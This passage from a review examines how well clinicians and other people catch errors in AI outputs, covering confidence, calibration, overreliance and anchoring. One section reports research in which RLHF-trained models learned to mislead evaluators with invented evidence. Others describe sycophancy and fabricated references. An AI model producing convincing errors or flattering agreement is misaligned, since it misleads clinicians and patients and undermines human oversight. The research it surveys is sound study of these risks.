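A reviewer sometimes has to judge a model's text from medical knowledge alone. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested this with 137 trainees in general practice at four Chinese hospitals. ChatGPT-4o had answered 386 questions from a medical examination and explained its answers. Senior doctors identified 87 faulty responses, including 13 with a correct answer but a wrong explanation. The trainees then judged a mixture of responses, half correct and half faulty. They worked in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up.

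The median trainee rejected 26% of the faulty responses and 14% of the correct ones. The paper calls accepting a faulty response a "false alarm", so its false alarm rate of 74% is the share of errors that got through. Overall accuracy was 55%, and a trainee who accepted everything would have scored 50%.

The signal detection measures from the first section indicate that the trainees missed errors mostly because they could barely tell faulty responses from correct ones. The study reports an average $d'$ of 0.39. The two rejection rates imply a criterion of about 0.86, close to the 0.75 of the invented reviewer who caught 60% of errors, so the trainees were not much more reluctant to reject responses than she was. Lowering their threshold to a neutral one would have led them to reject about nine more correct responses for every ten extra errors they caught.

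Trainees who often used AI tended to apply a stricter standard, but the researchers did not show that these trainees were better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Trainees were least accurate on the clinical cases, where ChatGPT-4o also did worst. Only 44% of its responses to these cases were correct when the senior doctors checked them.

The 26% is not a fair estimate for a doctor signing a visit note. The trainees averaged 26 years old, a third had never used AI, and they had no patient in front of them. Their situation was closer to that of a junior doctor asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar condition.

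### Why a count of edits does not measure safety

Hospitals can easily count how many drafts clinicians change, and by how much, but these counts don't necessarily show that review is working. Editing does often improve a draft. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write documents from scratch for six simulated patients. Blinded specialists scored the documents out of ten.

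| Document | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited | Written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Only 17 doctors finished the trial, and in the main analysis the advantage of edited drafts over handwritten documents was statistically significant only for referral letters. One specialist scored all the documents for a given patient, so the scores may reflect that person's taste. Takayama and colleagues also did not count the errors that editors left in, so a document that gained two points for accuracy and style could still contain a wrong dose.

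Editing can also remove good material. In a Korean study summarised in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians edited 300 AI drafts of discharge notes. The edited notes scored higher than handwritten ones for completeness and correctness, but lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of five). The physicians may have cut details they considered unnecessary, and a shorter note can be easier to use, but some of those edits removed content that the raters valued.

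An edit also doesn't show that the clinician found the error. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty message unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so for each message at least four physicians must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted edits would have recorded them as having checked the draft.

Doctors change drafts for many reasons other than errors. In Taylor's pilot, physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they rated, but they left only 15% unedited in the larger sample for which the software company supplied editing data. The ear, nose and throat specialists were an extreme example, giving full marks to all 26 drafts they rated but changing a median of 34% of the words in the notes with editing data. Family doctors changed 8%, although some of their drafts received very low marks.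 There were only three ear, nose and throat specialists, and the notes they rated may not be the ones with editing data, but the most plausible explanation is that they were rewriting correct notes in their own style.

More editing may mean that the drafts are worse. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted messages can give physicians more editing to do. If a hospital's edit count rises after a software update, its staff may have become more careful, or the new version may be making more mistakes.

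The size of an edit, like the number of edits, is a poor guide to how well clinicians catch errors. Correcting "mitral stenosis" to "multiple sclerosis" changes two words, less than 1% of a 300-word note, but could prevent years of confusion about the patient's history. Rewriting the opening paragraph might change 20% of the words without correcting any errors. A doctor may also sign a note unchanged because it had no errors.

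## Do people know when they have missed an error?

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note unchanged may feel sure that the drug dose in it is right, think that 19 of the last 20 notes she signed were free of errors, and believe that she would spot a wrong dose if a draft contained one. Researchers have measured all three kinds of belief, as confidence in an answer, an estimate of a total score, and belief in one's ability to verify. A person can be right about one and wrong about another, so the doctor may know that about one note in 20 has an error but have no idea which one.

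Being careful is different from all of these because it consists of what a clinician does, such as opening the chart or recalculating the dose. If she signs a note within seconds because earlier drafts were fine, she may know that she hasn't checked it. A colleague who reads every line and still misses a wrong dose is right to think he was careful, even though he is wrong to think the note is correct. The common claim that AI users believe they are careful when they are not describes someone who barely looked but believes he looked closely, which is not true of either clinician.

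Most of the evidence comes from quizzes and logic problems, with students or online volunteers in place of clinicians.

### Confidence in an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also get advice from a language model. The researchers chose details that few web pages mention and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered the questions incorrectly. In the first experiment, the model answered live. In the others, participants saw one of three wrong answers it had given earlier.

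| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

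Across all the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it.

Only experiment 2 asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. (Asking this may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why fewer people in that experiment said "I don't know".) Without the AI, unpaid participants had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so they had a good idea of how little they knew. With the AI, their average confidence was 75.9, but they got only 10% right.

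In the paid groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering made money on average only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 2, paid participants asked for advice slightly less often than unpaid ones (4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44) and got more answers right, but their confidence with the AI was still 73.5. At those rates, the average person would lose about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 8 cents without it.

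Someone who is 73% sure of an answer should take the bet, so these participants acted reasonably given what they believed. Their mistake was believing that the answers were probably right.

In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, so everyone in the AI groups saw a wrong answer to every question. Anyone who answered correctly or declined to answer must have rejected the advice. The catch rate was therefore at least 8% without pay and at least 21% with pay. The true rates are higher if some people rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one.

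### What "cognitive surrender" means

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which people give a tool part of a task but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator.

The three experiments used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult or ignore a version of ChatGPT shown beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a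 short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the AI got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they opened the chat for only about half of the questions. The second experiment gave some participants a 30-second limit. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table covers only the questions on which people consulted the AI.

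| Experiment | Condition | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 359 people, in a laboratory | No time limit or pay | 20% | 7% |
| 2: 485 people, in a laboratory and online | No time limit | 25% | 20% |
| | 30 seconds per question | 28% | 33% |
| 3: 450 people, online | No pay or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| | Pay and feedback | 42% | 8% |

With pay and feedback, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. In the signal detection terms of the first section, $d'$ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they got better at telling right advice from wrong, not just readier to reject advice. Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Feedback seems less realistic than pay in a hospital, because a doctor who signs a faulty note may not hear about it for months, if ever. Under time pressure, people rejected right answers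 at least as often as wrong ones, though some people counted as rejecting an answer may have run out of time.

In the first experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. But most of the overconfidence was there without the AI, as unaided participants were already about 20 points more confident than they were accurate. With the AI, average accuracy was about 51%, so the gap was 26 points. The AI added only about six points of overconfidence, far less than in the film quiz. Questions with a tempting wrong answer make people feel sure even without AI, whereas questions about obscure films do not.

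In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer. Their confidence averaged 82.2% with the AI available and 77.5% on a single question without it, and was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Higher confidence still predicted correct answers, but only slightly. A person who was ten points more confident had 22% higher odds of being correct, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. If doctors were like these participants, a hospital that asked them to recheck the notes they felt least sure of would catch a few more errors but miss most of them.

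### Estimates of a total score

People can also misjudge how well they have done overall. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues ran two experiments on this for *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Dolan (2025) describes both in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. In the first, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the entrance test for US law schools and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They scored about 13 on average, roughly three points more than an earlier group that took the same test without AI, but they thought they had scored about 17.

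ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people using it, so they would have done better to accept everything it told them. Part of their four-point overestimate therefore came from good advice they rejected or failed to use.

The second experiment, with 452 people, had a proper comparison group and offered a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score. The AI group again scored higher and overestimated its performance. In the group without AI, the weakest participants overestimated their performance most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, whereas weak and strong participants in the AI group overestimated by similar amounts. Participants were also highly confident in individual answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

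*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) suggests that this happens because people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce. AI improves their work much faster than it improves their understanding, so they come to overrate themselves. This is plausible, but the differences between weak and strong participants may have disappeared for a simpler reason. If most people copy most of their answers from the same model, their scores will be similar whatever their ability, and so will the gaps between their actual and estimated scores.

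Learners also tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise a task with support they will not have in the test, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). It gives the example of students who practised with unrestricted access to an LLM, did worse in a later exam without it and did not recognise the decline. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because judging what one has learned is different from judging answers just taken from a model.

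Overconfidence can also lead to underreliance on AI. Koch summarises *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. A senior doctor who overestimates her skill may therefore catch more of a model's errors than a modest colleague, because she rejects more of its outputs, correct ones included.

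### Belief in one's ability to verify

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they could prove that a solution was correct. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included the same four mathematical problems, from "What is 20% of 150?" to a problem about maximising profit under several constraints. In the last survey, 93.8% thought their solution to the profit problem was correct and 80.0% said they could prove it. Only 11 of the 23 answers (47.8%) were correct.

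These percentages cannot all describe the same people. No whole number of people out of 22 or 23 comes to 80.0%, so that figure must come from a smaller group. The study asked only participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem to rate their confidence in the solution, whereas the 47.8% includes everyone's answers. If, for example, 12 of 15 people said they could prove their solution, as few as one of those 12 could have been wrong, because there were 11 correct answers in the whole sample. More of them were probably wrong, but the published percentages don't establish this.

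The study has other weaknesses. The participants were volunteers from a single campus, nobody worked without AI for comparison, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. A summary table lists accuracy on the profit problem as 13.0%, which contradicts the count of 11 correct answers. Above all, Hümmer and colleagues never tested whether anyone could verify a solution. They suggest that future studies could give people faulty AI solutions and see whether they find the errors.

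The survey is more useful for showing how much people's confidence depends on what they are asked. When the researchers asked in the same survey about complex problems in general, only 59.1% of participants thought they could check whether a solution was correct, down from 65.0% in the first survey. Participants were becoming less sure that they could check solutions in general, but most still felt able to vouch for the particular answer in front of them. Doctors might likewise tell their hospital that AI drafts are hard to check, yet feel confident about every draft they have signed. In the last survey, 69.6% of participants said they used AI to check correctness, so checking did not necessarily mean using an independent source.

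An experiment with programmers compared belief with performance more directly. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks in which mistakes could create security holes. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a model now several generations old. They wrote less secure code than those without the assistant and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote code with fewer holes.

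Another experiment from that period, *Lost at C* by Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, found much less harm. In it, 58 student programmers wrote code in C, and the assistant raised the rate of serious security bugs by no more than about 10%. The effect on security seems to vary with the task and the tool. Perry's finding about false belief needs to be repeated with current assistants, which write better code and can test it themselves. Koch's review, which covers work up to March 2026, lists coding and clinical reasoning among the areas where the wider pattern still needs to be replicated.

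### Carelessness, reasonable trust or poor self-knowledge

Whether trust is sensible depends on what a person could have known at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But nobody told the participants that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the model, and nothing in the procedure revealed its errors. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to models like these had good reason to expect a correct answer.

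Marcoccia and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that some people must have abandoned correct answers of their own, because people with the AI got fewer questions right. That is a real harm, but confidence without the AI averaged 30 out of 100. Many of the abandoned answers were therefore probably hesitant guesses, and it isn't foolish to drop a guess for a source that seems reliable.

Delegating to the AI was not obviously a bad choice in Shaw and Nave's first experiment either. A person who copied every answer from the AI would have got about half the questions right, slightly more than people did on their own, with much less effort. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is not inherently irrational.

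They count every wrong answer that a person accepted from the AI as surrender, but their data contain the final answer and not the thinking before it. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and 54% of unaided answers were wrong. A participant might have wrongly worked out that the ball costs ten cents, then asked the AI and found that it agreed. She would count as having surrendered, although she had thought about the problem and sought a second opinion.

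Pay and feedback doubled the catch rate in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, so many of the people who missed errors without these incentives must have been able to catch them. They seem to have made little effort, which may be quite reasonable for an unpaid puzzle. But even with pay and feedback, people adopted the AI's wrong answer 58% of the time, so lack of motivation can't be the whole explanation, unless 20 cents was too little to motivate them.

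Poor self-knowledge seems to fit the results best, but it is hard to separate from a mistaken opinion of the AI. Someone who copies an answer from a source she believes is right three times out of four can honestly say she is 75% confident in it. If the source is right less often, she has misjudged the source but may still know her own abilities very well. Similarly, Fernandes's participants may have guessed 17 out of 20 because they thought ChatGPT would get about 17. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask people how well they thought the AI had done and how well they thought they would have done without it.

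A faulty system doesn't always make people more confident. In the heart-sound experiment, clinicians' confidence in their answers fell as the system failed, but only six of the 48 reported the decline without prompting.

### How rarely anyone measures care

If we judge carefulness by what people do, studies have to record what they did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that researchers often conflate: whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. It also distinguishes trying to check from checking successfully. All 18 studies in its table examined the effect on decisions, six examined checking and only two examined suspicion. The review concentrates on tools that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, so it doesn't cover the whole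 field, but the imbalance is large.

Most of the studies above have the same gap. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up the answer elsewhere. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people opened the chat and what they answered. Hümmer and colleagues relied on self-reports.

Fernandes's team came closest, because it had the chat logs. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often just pasted in the problem and accepted the reply. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that they "blindly trusted the system". The logs are good evidence that people did not question ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they did not check its answers, since someone can read an explanation closely or work through the problem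 on paper without typing anything.

None of these studies asked participants how carefully they had checked and then compared their answers with a record of their checking. Koch also summarises a survey of 319 knowledge workers that asked about effort. Those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. These are self-reports, but they suggest that many of those who trusted AI most knew they were thinking less, which is evidence against the idea that AI users always think they are being careful.

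## Why does a confident or polished answer mislead?

Someone who copies an answer from a model usually feels about as sure of it as she does of the model. If she doesn't know whether the model's earlier answers were right, she has to judge by how confident and well written this one seems.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the largest of the probabilities for A, B, C and D as the model's confidence. Users rarely see these probabilities, and the wording is often their only sign of how confident the model is. Some products display a confidence score, which developers may calculate from the internal probabilities, but a language model can also write "80%" as ordinary text.

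These signs can conflict. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) give a made-up example in which the model chooses a wrong answer and gives it a probability of 46%, but a person who reads the model's explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

Wording is also easy to change. The same researchers had GPT-3.5 explain its correct answer to a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. When they told it to sound sure, it wrote "I am sure that the answer is [A]". When they told it to sound unsure, it gave a hesitant explanation for the same answer and wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, even though they were stuck together.

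### A calibrated model can still be wrong about this patient

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence. For each bin $B_m$, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are correct, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

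$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about drug doses. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%). It states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by eight percentage points on average. ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence the same, and this model is overconfident when it states 90% and underconfident when it states 60%.

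Now suppose a new version gets 54 of the first 60 right and 24 of the other 40. Its ECE is zero, but it still gives 22 wrong answers, six of them with 90% confidence. A doctor looking at one of those six sees the same confidence score as on the 54 correct answers.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The new version in the example is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.71.

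Real models do about as well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

A model must withhold many more of its correct answers as its confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two equal bell curves, as in the signal detection model of the first section, a model with an AUC of 0.85 would have to withhold about 46% of its correct answers to reach that 5%. A model with an AUC of 0.70 would have to withhold about 96%. This helps to explain why most leading models rarely decline to answer, even though they hallucinate more as a result.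 The results behind the 0.70 to 0.85 range date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may discriminate better.

All these figures also depend on scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures like ECE, which come from classification research, miss many of the ways a language model's confidence can fail to match reality. It isn't clear, for instance, what a single confidence score would mean for a visit note that is right in every sentence but one.

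### What readers make of an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues tested how closely users' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with the model's ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers then compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities.

| Model | Questions | AUC, model's internal confidence | AUC, people reading its explanations |
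|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (a small version) | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their written answers left most of it out. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard for the models.

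In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in tone and length. They were much less confident in the answer after reading "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". They were also more confident after long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than after short ones (34 words), and least confident when the response gave only an answer and a statement of confidence. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

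Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the tone happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence in the model's answers tracked its accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own multiple-choice answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Doctors reading about their own specialty would know more, and might be able to look the answer up.

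### Physicians and false abstracts

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims. The other half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors would have acted on 31 of the 40 true abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones.

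If declining to act on an abstract counts as rejecting it, the doctors rejected 43% of the false abstracts and 23% of the true ones. That gives a $d'$ of about 0.6, slightly better than the 0.39 of the Chinese trainees who judged ChatGPT's exam answers. The gap was 20 percentage points, so Yesil overstates the result in writing that doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. But with only 80 ratings, the odds ratio of 2.55 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 6.73, so the doctors may have had no ability to tell the abstracts apart, or a fair amount.

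The results don't really support Yesil's claim that polished writing tricked the doctors. True and false abstracts received almost the same scores for structure (3.23 and 3.20) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43), so writing quality didn't help the doctors spot the false ones. To test whether good writing also persuaded them, the researchers would have needed badly written abstracts for comparison. Grammar scores did not differ between the abstracts that doctors would act on and the rest. Scores for structure, precision and perceived accuracy did, but we would expect doctors to act on abstracts they believed.

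An abstract is also hard to judge alone, even when a person wrote it. A doctor can check whether the claim fits what she already knows, but she needs the full study to find out whether the evidence supports it. The doctors were answering a survey, and some might have looked for the full paper before changing a patient's treatment.

### Quotations, scores and agreement

People who know a subject well can do much better than this. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players teamed up with AI systems. On the bonus questions, each team agreed on its own answer before seeing answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

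The confidence scores were little use for choosing between answers. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Over the tournaments, decisions based on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Each system's score might be informative by itself, but 93% from one system need not mean the same as 93% from another. The players seem to have realised this, because they cited the scores in only 2.2% of the decisions where they revised an answer.

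To see what made explanations convincing, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. The presence of quotations predicted with 70% accuracy whether people would choose an explanation, and word overlap did so with 63% accuracy. The best predictors of whether the AI was right were another language model's judgments of whether it had understood the question (76%) and reasoned coherently (72%). These are correlations, so the quotations themselves may not have persuaded people.

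Quotations were also sometimes a useful guide. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. One team correctly chose an AI with 80% confidence over one with 95% because it trusted the first AI's citation. The players had the question in front of them and could check the quotation quickly. A reference to a medical paper takes longer to check. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or beat senior orthopaedic trainees on an exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct answers and sound reasoning.

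Agreement was the most common reason for revising an answer, cited in 54.8% of cases. But when one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

Gor and colleagues conclude that underreliance (3.9%) was more common than overreliance (1.7%). The percentages have different denominators. Underreliance is a share of the occasions when an AI could have corrected the team, and overreliance is a share of the occasions when the team was right to begin with. In 1,440 decisions, teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer about ten times and failed to adopt a correct AI answer perhaps 20 to 30 times.

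But the 1.7% leaves out every case in which a team with no good answer accepted a wrong one from the AI. Teams had no answer, or were unsure of theirs, in about half of the decisions. They took an AI's answer in 96.3% of these, and the AI was right in 73.4% of the cases where they did. That implies they accepted roughly 190 wrong answers, all of which would count as overreliance if the word means accepting a wrong output. Taking the AI's answer is sensible in a quiz, because a team with no answer has little to lose by trying one. But a wrong answer may well be worse than none for a doctor with no view of her own, because she can usually order a test or ask a colleague instead.

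### Training on human approval

Convincing errors may partly result from how developers train language models. A common last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss an error, the wrong answer is rewarded as highly as a right one. The language model can therefore learn to make errors that people don't notice, without anybody intending it.

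In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs produced before and after the training. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people caught fewer of their errors.

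| Task | What the training rewarded | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. On the story questions, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

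In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. In 86% to 88% of examples, the language model saw too little of the story to work out the correct answer. With a newer model and the full stories, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Even when they shortened the stories again, the newer model did not gain reward by becoming less accurate, though it learned little.

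They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not test human evaluators again. Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that other developers also shorten texts during training, and that the team hid the stories to imitate raters who don't have time to read them. That describes some raters fairly, but it is no longer reasonable to take the percentages in the table as typical of RLHF. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that a model will learn to persuade if it can't find the right answer and nobody rewarding it can check the source.

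Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces such behaviour to the ratings people give in training. If they prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then amplifies it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to confirm her suspected diagnosis may therefore learn less from its agreement than she thinks.

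Challenging the model doesn't solve this. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed the answer in 4% to 11% of cases, although the question adds no information. A changed answer may therefore be a concession to the user. A repeated answer isn't very reassuring either. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and changes at most 11% of its answers, it must repeat nearly half of its errors, even if every change is a correction.

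### Can people learn to discount a model's confidence?

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out quickly when the model was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a cloud of coloured dots for one second, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. Each person did this 50 times, and the AI was wrong half the time. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

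One group had an overconfident AI, which typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. At first these participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted only 19%, and their overall accuracy had risen from 55% to 87%. An underconfident AI gave similar results. A fourth group had an AI whose confidence was higher when it was wrong, and 44% of the participants in that group failed to learn this.

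The task was easier than the one clinicians face. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, so participants mainly had to learn which cut-off to use. With an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85, and half of the answers wrong, a person using the best cut-off would judge only about 65% to 77% of answers correctly (again assuming bell curves of equal width). Feedback can help people correct for a model that is always overconfident, but it can't make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

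The quiz players also learned from experience. When their two AI teammates disagreed, the players' rate of picking the correct one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

Nobody seems to have measured how often clinics provide this kind of feedback. Some clinicians do get it. For example, a radiologist who recalls a woman because of a mark on her mammogram can learn the biopsy result, perhaps within weeks. But if he and the software both miss a cancer, he may not find out until years later, if at all. An error in a note may be noticed only if the patient reads the note, as Rebecca Green did.

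Even when clinicians get feedback, errors may be too rare for them to learn from quickly. Li and Steyvers's participants saw about 25 wrong answers in a session with a median length of nine minutes. If a hospital's model is wrong 2% of the time, a clinician would have to review about 1,250 outputs, and learn whether each was correct, to see 25 errors. Patients' outcomes are also less clear feedback than a message that the AI was wrong. In the fictitious drug trial, a meaningless label still swayed doctors who saw every outcome.

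## Why does trying to be careful fail?

A reviewer can distrust a polished answer, read every line and still miss an error. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Researchers have tested some of them on clinicians working with AI, while others come mostly from experiments in which people searched pictures for hidden objects.

### The pull of a displayed answer

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first number or answer one sees. If it affects review, we would expect clinicians to shift towards a model's answer even when they would have done better alone.

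The most direct test is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with estimates from a working AI model, which was accurate on only about half of the images.

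The experts' final estimates gave nearly equal weight to their own first estimates (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). They moved towards the AI's estimates even when this made them less accurate, though they moved less when its advice was poor. On average, the AI's advice cut their error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

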